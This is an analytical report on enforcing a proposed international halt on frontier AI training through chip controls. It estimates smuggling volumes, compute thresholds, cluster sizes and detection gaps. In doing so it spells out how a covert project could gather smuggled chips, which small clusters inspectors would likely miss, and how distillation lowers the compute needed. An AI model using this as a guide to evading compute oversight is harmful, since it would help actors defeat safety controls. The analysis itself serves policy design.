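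In exchange, members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial. A technical body would track each new chip from the factory to its installation in a declared facility. Non-members would also need authorisation to buy other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including smartphone processors, so a country that refused to join could lose access to much more than AI servers.

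Members also get some protection for the chips they already have. The draft lets them sabotage or seize a state's hardware, or attack it as a last resort, if they have credible evidence that the state is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues describe the freedom to make and own chips without such a response as a positive incentive to join. They also think most governments would join once they understood the danger, and that sanctions could persuade some of the rest.

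*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists a similar idea, Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the same method, but its aim is to stabilise AI progress, not halt it. Governments would treat AI chips like enriched uranium, licensing each sale, requiring notice of each resale and supervising the disposal of old chips. The controls are meant to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states.

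### Chips for commitments in the Diffusion Framework

The closest thing to a real offer of this kind was the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which the Trump administration declined to enforce four months later. It put most countries in a middle tier, where chip limits rose with the commitments a government or company made. The table counts chips as H100 equivalents.

| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit |
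|---|---|
| One company placing small orders | About 1,700, outside the country's cap |
| A country with no agreement with Washington | 50,000 |
| A country with an agreement | 100,000 |
| A company with "national validated end user" status | 320,000 over two years, outside the country's cap |

According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government doubled its cap by aligning its export controls, clean energy and technology security with the United States. The figure for validated companies comes from Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). To qualify, a company had to make verifiable promises about physical and cyber security and give assurances about human rights. Its government also needed an agreement with the United States first, according to The Diplomat's *The US AI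 Diffusion Framework* (2025). According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), Washington left validated companies' purchases out of the national cap to encourage foreign firms to adopt American standards.

A country that signed and had one validated company could therefore have bought about 420,000 H100e, compared with 50,000 for a country that did not sign. The 370,000 difference is more than half of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered to all of China by the end of 2025, so for a mid-sized country, smuggling would have been a poor substitute for signing.

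Nobody knows how many governments would have signed, because the framework ended before they had to choose. Its terms were also worse than a halt's in one respect, because buyers would have agreed to stay behind while American companies went on, whereas a halt would stop the sellers too. BIS set the quotas for validated companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

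The UAE has since accepted a bargain of this kind, but G42's April 2027 deadline has not yet forced Washington to decide whether to withdraw the chips.

### What a refuser keeps

A country that refuses to join a halt still has the chips it owns, the chips it can make, and whatever it can rent abroad or smuggle. A member can also own, make and rent chips, under inspection, and can buy them legally. Smuggling therefore weakens the incentive to join only to the extent that it replaces legal purchases. If a country outside the halt can smuggle a tenth of the chips it could have bought as a member, joining would still give it access to the other nine tenths.

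The table applies this to a state with no chip industry and to one placed like China.

| In H100e | State with no chip industry | State placed like China |
|---|---|---|
| Already owned | Little | About 1.8 million |
| Made at home | None | About 184,000 a year |
| Rented abroad | Whatever members allow | About 1 million, if members allow it |
| Smuggled | 29,000 to 141,000 over two or three years | 73,000 to 480,000 a year |
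| Legal purchases as a member | 100,000 to 420,000 over two or three years | 880,000 to 3.4 million a year |
| Share of legal purchases that smuggling replaces | 7% to more than all | 2% to 55% |

For the first state, legal purchases equal the Diffusion Framework's limits for a country that signed. The smuggling figures assume the state finds a front company like Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case. The low figure is the $510 million batch that prosecutors say reached China, and the high figure is everything Company-1 bought.

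The figures for China's existing chips are ChinaTalk's estimates for the end of 2025. Domestic production and the low smuggling figure come from Grunewald's forecast for 2026, and the high smuggling figure is Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The figures for legal purchases are the number of H200s and similar chips that American companies were approved to ship to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the much larger number they asked to ship. Those requests may include speculative orders, and treating six months of them as a year's demand is a guess.

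The state with no chip industry is unlikely to reach its high-end figure. It would have to spend $2.5 billion through a network with insiders at the server maker, which, as far as anyone knows, even Chinese buyers have seldom managed. The group charged in Taiwan moved 74 servers, about 1,300 H100e, or around 1% of the smallest legal allowance in the table. Most governments could probably smuggle enough for a few laboratories or an intelligence agency, but not for their companies and hospitals.

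A country's reason to join also depends on how much more smuggled chips cost than legal ones. At the prices dealers quoted in China in late 2025, a fixed budget bought about 85% as many smuggled B300 servers as legal ones in the United States. By April 2026 it bought 54%, and by December about 17%, though few servers may have sold at December's asking prices. In late 2025, then, a buyer with the right contacts lost little by using the black market, apart from Nvidia's support. If controls under a halt leaked that badly, a country with good smuggling contacts would save little on chips by joining.

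China's main alternatives to legally imported chips are the chips its own industry makes and those it already has. Its government has also shown that it places little value on legal access to US chips. In 2026 it withheld import approval for H200s that Washington had cleared. Chinese companies wanted them, but a treaty would have to persuade the government, which wants the companies to buy Chinese chips. Even ending smuggling completely would probably not be enough to persuade China to join a halt.

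China would have reason to join only if the United States stopped too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so neither country has much reason to stop by itself. They also think no agreement is viable unless both join. In their plan, China is a founding member and helps to ration chips, and the inducement to join is meant for other countries.

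For those other countries, renting chips may be a bigger loophole than smuggling them. The draft would let non-members use chips in member countries over a network, as long as inspectors monitor the data centres. A country that refused to join could then still run today's AI models for its banks and ministries. It would lack only chips on its own soil, which some governments want for security and others would willingly do without. Scher and colleagues note that members could ban such access. Washington's November 2026 rule on remote access by Chinese companies is a first attempt at something similar, but its legal basis is disputed.

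### Do the wrong countries want the chips?

One objection is that permitted chips appeal least to the countries a halt most needs to restrain. A government determined to build a superintelligence would not give up that goal to run approved chatbots. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint and has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left it and built them despite sanctions.

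The offer can still be useful if it brings in every country except those determined to refuse. Few governments could pay for frontier training even if they wanted it, and refusers can no longer openly buy chips in any country that joins. Against the refusers, the draft relies on denial, sanctions and, in the end, force. Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences North Korea faced were not enough.

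A determined government could also join to get the chips and then cheat or leave. Membership would give it hundreds of thousands of chips that it could never have smuggled. The draft requires a country to give a year's notice before leaving and to hand over or disable its larger clusters, but it might not comply. Scher and colleagues worry more about chip-making equipment, because chips last only a few years but a factory can keep producing them. They would therefore require the leading powers to agree unanimously before anyone sells such equipment, even to a member. They also mention off-switches that the United States and China could install in each other's clusters.

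Members that follow the rules face the opposite risk, that their chip supply might not last. The leading powers could cap worldwide chip production and amend the treaty without the other members' votes, and inspectors could order members to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify. The United States has also reversed its policies on both the Diffusion Framework and the H20 chip within months. A government that doubts it will still get chips in five years has less reason to accept inspections now, however well the controls prevent smuggling.

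### Why would a transit country help?

Transit countries earn money from evasion and currently have little duty to stop it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that cloud companies go where power is cheap and rules are light, that these places are not always aligned with Washington, and that every new overseas data centre is another possible route for diversion.

But the profits are small compared with the legal trade. If the whole $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records was smuggled servers, and middlemen added the 28% markup seen in one deal from about 2024, they would have earned about $0.7 billion over two years. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in the same period were very roughly $27 billion. A Malaysian government that had to choose between the two trades would keep the legal one.

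The people who profit from smuggling chips would not bear the loss of legal supply. A broker in Penang keeps his markup whether or not Malaysia's data centres get their next delivery, and a customs officer gains nothing by opening boxes. The threat of losing supply works only if the government responds with its own penalties and inspections. There are signs that governments will do this when their access to chips is at stake. Taiwan has linked its plan to criminalise unlicensed exports of AI servers to China to its trade agreement with the United States. Malaysia introduced its permit rule a few months after Washington asked it to monitor shipments of Nvidia chips.

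A treaty would also cut off chips to non-members, so any diversion would have to begin inside a member state. The draft would require members to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, wait for approval, and update a register of their clusters every 90 days, including serial numbers where available. Malaysia's permit rule covers only chips that leave the country or pass through it, so it does not track servers that stay. Forged papers could still defeat some of these checks, but the member government would be responsible for any unexplained shortfall.

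The controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 are a useful comparison because the European Union, Japan and other suppliers joined the United States in imposing them. Restricted goods still got through, and the shell company in Harithas's report that bought microelectronics for Russia was in Cyprus, an EU member. Such cases show that a wide coalition of suppliers does not close every route, but not how much it reduced the flow.

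### Does a total cut-off pay for its own evasion?

A complete ban would raise the price of a smuggled server and so the reward for smuggling, which would make enforcement harder. But a country that refused to join the halt would pay that higher price, so each smuggled chip would become a worse substitute for a legal one. The ban would weaken the country's incentive to join only if the reward attracted so many smugglers that they delivered more chips despite the higher price.

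Smuggling on today's scale seems less likely if China joins the halt. China is by far the largest known buyer of smuggled AI chips, and the countries that still refused to join would have smaller budgets. Smugglers now rely on hundreds of Chinese customers and dozens of dealers. They would be left with a few governments, which intelligence agencies would be watching. If China stayed out, demand for smuggled chips would be at least as large as it is today, and it would grow if Chinese companies also lost the chips they rent.

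Scher and colleagues propose banning the production of new AI chips as a fallback if members cannot stop smuggling. That would leave no new chips to smuggle, but it would also take away most of what the treaty offers a country without chips, since it could no longer buy new ones.

### Why today's leakage may mislead

Current smuggling could overstate how much a treaty would leak. One government runs the controls, with a small enforcement staff and, for much of the period, no licence requirement in the main transit countries. Ansari observes that the controls depend on someone detecting diversion through third countries but provide no way to do it. Avellar and Grunewald think several better checks could be running within about a year and could later help monitor an international agreement. They argue that a check does not have to be unbeatable if it makes evasion more expensive.

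China's attitude matters even more. Chinese law allows dealers to resell restricted chips openly, and public universities have bought them. If China joined the halt, it would have to police these chips instead. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into the country, and they want each member to find and register its own clusters. Chinese police could run sting operations against dealers, and the government could buy the chips or move them into monitored buildings without taking ownership.

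The H200s held up in Hong Kong suggest that Beijing can control chip imports when it wants to, at least declared ones. Hidden shipments are harder to stop, and Beijing might choose not to look very hard for them, particularly if it suspected the United States was hiding chips of its own. The draft therefore gives each country its own inspection effort and doesn't rely on either one's word.

Current smuggling could also understate the problem, because for much of the period Chinese companies could buy H20s legally and rent chips abroad. A country that refused to join the halt and lost both options would have much more reason to smuggle, so smuggling could exceed the amount delivered in 2025.

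Smuggling by commercial traders also doesn't show what a government could do. Flying Tiger's operators allegedly relied on a false lease and borrowed money to buy the chips. A state could use its intelligence service, diplomatic missions and aircraft, and would not have to make a profit. Ansari treats commercial actors, other non-state groups and national governments as separate kinds of adversary. He argues that hardware checks should aim to reveal tampering, because nobody can make a chip that a determined state cannot break.

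The comparison will also change over time. Chips can support a treaty because few companies can make the best ones, and Ansari warns that this concentration may not last. Building a meter into a chip to count its calculations would take 18 months to four years, by an estimate he cites, and it would be another four years before enough of the world's chips had one. If China or anyone else learns to mass-produce good AI chips before then, countries that refuse to join will have another supplier, and the offer of legal Nvidia chips will be worth less even if nobody smuggles any.

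## Could smuggled chips supply a training run that a halt forbids?

A halt on frontier AI also has to stop anyone from secretly gathering enough chips to train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues argue that this danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than the percentage that leak. If inspectors had been watching 99% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, the remaining 1% would have equalled about 220,000 H100s. That is more than enough for a training run as large as the one that produced Grok 4, a leading model that xAI released in July 2025.

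### What the draft treaty forbids

Researchers measure a training run by its total number of calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues' draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval from inspectors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's shorter *Summary* (2026) gives the same limits. A single eight-chip Blackwell server, equivalent to about 18 H100s, exceeds the draft's limit of 16 H100s for undeclared clusters.

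The draft rates an H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If each chip achieves 40% of its rated speed, it performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A run of 10²⁴ operations then takes about 29,000 chip-days, or 1,000 H100s for 29 days.

| Run | FLOP | H100s and time at 40% of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
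| Draft treaty: approval needed | 10²² | 16 for 18 days |
| Draft treaty: ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 100 for 29 days |
| Draft treaty: ban on new training | 10²⁴ | 1,000 for 29 days |
| European Union: extra duties for developers | 10²⁵ | 10,000 for 29 days |
| Grok 4, as Epoch AI estimates it | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 for 146 days |

Some frontier models released since Grok 4 have probably used more compute. The training times could also be shorter. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast as 16-bit. In their table, 1,000 H100s therefore reach the compute threshold for the ban on new training in 12 days.

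### How quickly would enough chips arrive?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers delivered 480,000 H100e to China in 2025. The next table shows how long it would take to supply each cluster at that rate, and how long if enforcement cut the flow by 90% or 99%. The last two columns assume the project starts training with the first chips and adds the rest as they arrive, which is possible because developers can pause a run and resume it on more machines.

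| H100e smuggled a year | 1,000 collected in | 100,000 collected in | 10²⁴ run finished in | 5 × 10²⁶ run finished in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480,000 | 18 hours | 2.5 months | 1 week | 5 months |
| 48,000 (cut by 90%) | 8 days | 2 years | 3 weeks | 16 months |
| 4,800 (cut by 99%) | 2.5 months | 21 years | 2 months | 4 years |

Cutting smuggling by 99% would make it practically impossible to collect the 100,000-chip cluster, but a project could still finish the large run in about four years with fewer chips. If chips arrive at a steady rate, their total computation grows with the square of the time, because the number of chips increases and the early ones have been running for longer. A hundredfold cut in smuggling therefore makes the run take only ten times as long.

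The draft's ban on new training is far more vulnerable to smuggling. Enforcement would have to cut the 2025 flow of smuggled chips by 99.8% to keep a single buyer from collecting the equivalent of 1,000 H100s within a year.

Some of the deliveries described earlier would have been large enough on their own to supply a training run that a halt forbids. Most of these deliveries are only alleged, and the training times assume that one buyer received all the chips and ran them together.

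| Delivery | H100e | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor's A100s | 126 | 8 months | 320 years |
| The Blackwell rack in Shanghai | 164 | 6 months | 240 years |
| Hao Global's shipment of November 2024 | 480 | 2 months | 83 years |
| The 74 servers in the Taiwan case | 1,300 | 3 weeks | 31 years |
| The $510 million batch in the Super Micro case | 29,000 | 1 day | 17 months |

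A training run on one rack in Shanghai could break the draft's ban within half a year, but only the largest batch of smuggled chips comes close to supplying the computation used to train Grok 4.

### Could one project put the chips to work?

Smuggled chips normally go to many buyers. One dealer's customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and the largest sale by a single broker on Epoch AI's list was 4,800 H100s. A project could get 1,000 chips from one large dealer or through four or five ordinary orders, but 100,000 would take about 21 sales of 4,800. Orders of that size attract attention, though attention has not always prevented diversion. A $120 million order by a broker who called himself William triggered an on-site inspection by Nvidia, but Epoch AI still lists the 2,400 chips as diverted.

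A buyer who can get only a tenth of the smuggled chips is in the same position as one who gets all of them after smuggling is cut by 90%. A buyer who gets 1% would still collect 1,000 H100e in two and a half months. Scattered sales would therefore do little to stop a buyer from breaking the draft's ban on new training, but they would make it much harder to gather enough chips for a run the size of Grok 4.

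A large cluster is also much harder to afford than a small one. A cluster of 1,000 H100e is about 55 eight-chip B300 servers, which would have cost about $32 million at late-2025 prices in China and $176 million at December 2026 asking prices. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would cost $3.2 billion or $17.6 billion at those prices, and an order of 5,500 servers would push prices up further. By comparison, MIRI puts the cost of a 10²⁴ run at around a million dollars, presumably with rented chips. A government could afford the larger sums, but few private buyers could, and a company that spent billions on smuggled chips would risk losing them all in one raid.

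The servers also need fast switches and cables to exchange data quickly. Public accounts of the smuggling cases mostly count chips and servers and include little about this equipment. The 72-chip racks avoid part of the problem because their chips come wired together, and seven racks have more computing power than 1,000 H100s. Mixed purchases are less convenient because a fast chip that shares work equally with a slow one has to wait for it. A developer can avoid the wait by giving different stages of the work to different chips. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, seems to have done this with its Kimi K2.7-Code model, in which researchers found traces of two generations of Nvidia hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026).

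Nvidia argues that nobody can run a data centre on chips that get no service, support or updates. This is a real problem for a company that has to keep a service running for years, but less of one for a forbidden training run, which is shorter. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody repaired any of them, a cluster would lose 4% of its chips over the 146 days of the larger run and less than 1% over the 29 days of the smaller one. Each failure can interrupt the whole run until engineers remove the faulty machine, so the project needs skilled staff more than it needs Nvidia. Broken chips might also be repaired. Scher and colleagues want governments to monitor the chip repair trade, and the draft treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

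### Did DeepSeek train on smuggled chips?

The best-known claim that a developer has trained on smuggled chips is The Information's December 2025 report, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using banned Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips went into data centres in countries that could lawfully buy them, and after the server suppliers had inspected the sites, the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) puts the number at 2,000 to 2,300 chips. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea far-fetched. PhoneArena also reports that DeepSeek denied the claim and said it was training the model on Nvidia H800s and Huawei chips.

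In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how Washington knew this or how DeepSeek got them. The official also predicted that the company would remove technical traces of the chips, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. CNews' *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026) notes that the official offered no evidence and that DeepSeek had earlier said it trained its R1 model mainly on H800s.

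Technical evidence arrived in November 2026 from UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI. Before training starts, software fills a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random-looking values calculated from a starting number called a seed. A GPU divides this job among its processing units. The H100 uses 132 of them, the B200 and B300 use 148, and the GB200 and GB300 use 152, so where the values from a given seed end up depends on the chip. Training overwrites most of these values, but some survive, for example in the weights for words that never appeared in the training data. The group tried about six trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts to see which ones reproduced the surviving values, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026).

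A physical B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in 2026, while an H100 reproduced none. The result was reversed for the older DeepSeek-V3. This matching method also gave the right answer for all 24 models tested whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). Six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips. The newest models tested from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese companies did not.

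This evidence is much stronger than an unnamed official's word, though outsiders have checked only part of it. Soha reports that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results, but DePue did not name the researchers, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November.

Even if every match is right, the method identifies only the hardware that created a model's starting values, not where that hardware was. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes the study's own caveat that it does not establish whether anyone violated export controls. DeepSeek could have used rented servers abroad. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro also matches the GB200 or GB300, not the B100s and B200s in The Information's report, so the smuggled chips described there could have created the starting values for V4-Flash but not for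 V4-Pro.

Both accounts describe clusters large enough to exceed the draft's compute limit on new training. A cluster of 2,000 to 2,300 Blackwells would do so in about six days, but would need around eight years for a run the size of Grok 4. UnemploymentLabs estimates that V4-Pro was trained on about 3,000 Blackwells, and Financial Express reports that training took two to three months. At 40% of peak speed, that run would have used 14 to 21 times the compute the draft allows. UnemploymentLabs says it is not confident in its chip counts, which depend on guesses about training data and efficiency.

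### What moves the threshold

A training run that breaks the draft's ban would not necessarily produce a dangerous model. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can download both. With 2025 methods, a smuggler who trained a model just over the limit would end up with one weaker than either. MIRI says it set the limits low on purpose, because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need and because the same amount of computing produces a more capable model each year.

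Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, and MIRI says newer data suggest a faster fall. At the threefold rate, a training run that needs 1,000 H100s today would need about 110 in two years. A little over four years of progress would cancel out a 99% cut in smuggling, and in less than six years a model as capable as Grok 4 would fit under the draft's limit. A single discovery can also cut the computing needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut it by a factor of seven.

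The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient. A few thousand smuggled chips are a much smaller danger if that ban holds, but if it fails, tighter chip controls only delay a forbidden training run. One commenter on MIRI's post thought 10²⁰ FLOP, about 28 hours on one H100, might be enough to build a superintelligence, but gave no argument for the figure. If that is right, no control on chips would help.

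A project could also start from an existing model. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. The draft therefore sets a separate, lower limit on further training. A cluster of 100 H100s, equivalent to six Blackwell servers, would pass that limit in about a month. Even if smuggling fell by 99%, that many chips would arrive in about eight days. The American official also said that DeepSeek's model probably relied on distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, according to Telegraph India. Distillation also lets a small cluster produce a more capable model than it otherwise could, as long as stronger models remain available to the public.

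Chips already smuggled into China matter as much as new deliveries. Suppose a treaty stopped all smuggling on its first day and Chinese police found 99% of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025. The remaining 6,600 would need under five days to exceed the draft's compute limit for new training, and about six years to complete a run the size of Grok 4.

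### How visible is a hidden cluster?

An H100 draws 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to the power use of an average American home. Cooling and other equipment add to that. The next table shows how hard they think each size of cluster is to find and their deadline for bringing it under monitoring, counted from the day the treaty takes effect.

| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10²⁴ at 40% | How easy to find | Deadline |
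|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 7 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 3 days | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 29 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.07 megawatts | 10 months | Hard below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 0.01 megawatts | 5 years | Hard | Year 2 |

A cluster large enough to train a model like Grok 4 needs its own substation and high-voltage lines, which satellites can photograph, and infrared cameras can detect its heat. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, however, uses about as much power as 1,000 homes and would be easy to miss in an industrial district.

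Ansari writes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing, and that no published study measures how often a test based on such data would raise a false alarm.

The deadlines leave a gap for clusters of between 100 and 1,000 H100s. The plan's deadline for finding a group with 900 H100s is day 100, but the group would pass 10²⁴ FLOP on day 33, or on day 13 at Scher and colleagues' own faster rate. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, and that large covert clusters would remain a problem.

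If the American official was right about Inner Mongolia, US intelligence had found a cluster of perhaps 5,000 H100e, smaller than the size Scher and colleagues think is easy to find. But the official spoke shortly before the model's release. Officials may have known about the cluster earlier, but to enforce a halt, they would have to find it and act before the run finished.

### What denial would need besides chip controls

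Export controls and customs checks could plausibly keep a project that relies on smuggled chips from repeating Grok 4's training run for several years, especially since a cluster that large is expensive and easy to see. They could not enforce the draft's ban on new training, because that would require stopping nearly every shipment and finding nearly every chip already delivered. The ban would have to rely mostly on other safeguards.

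The most important measure is a search inside each country. Besides the stings and buy-backs described earlier, police can follow sales records, and customs could watch for the fast network switches that link servers into a cluster. Insiders may be even more useful, since even a small data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers and people who know how to train a model. The draft would protect whistleblowers, and member states would interview technicians and researchers. Software that reports a chip's location would help against ordinary traders, but owners of existing chips could refuse the update, and a state could probably defeat it.

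If inspectors learned of a 1,000-chip cluster three weeks into a run, they would have only about a week to get inside and switch it off. The draft allows inspections at short notice, but the United States and China must both agree to each one, and either might hesitate to approve an inspection of its own site.

The research ban and the limit on further training of existing models would have to cover what chip controls miss, and both are harder to verify than a count of chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. That is few enough to track, though tracking them would restrict their freedom somewhat. Nobody can recall published weights, so each strong model whose weights developers publish before a halt reduces the number of smuggled chips a violator would need.
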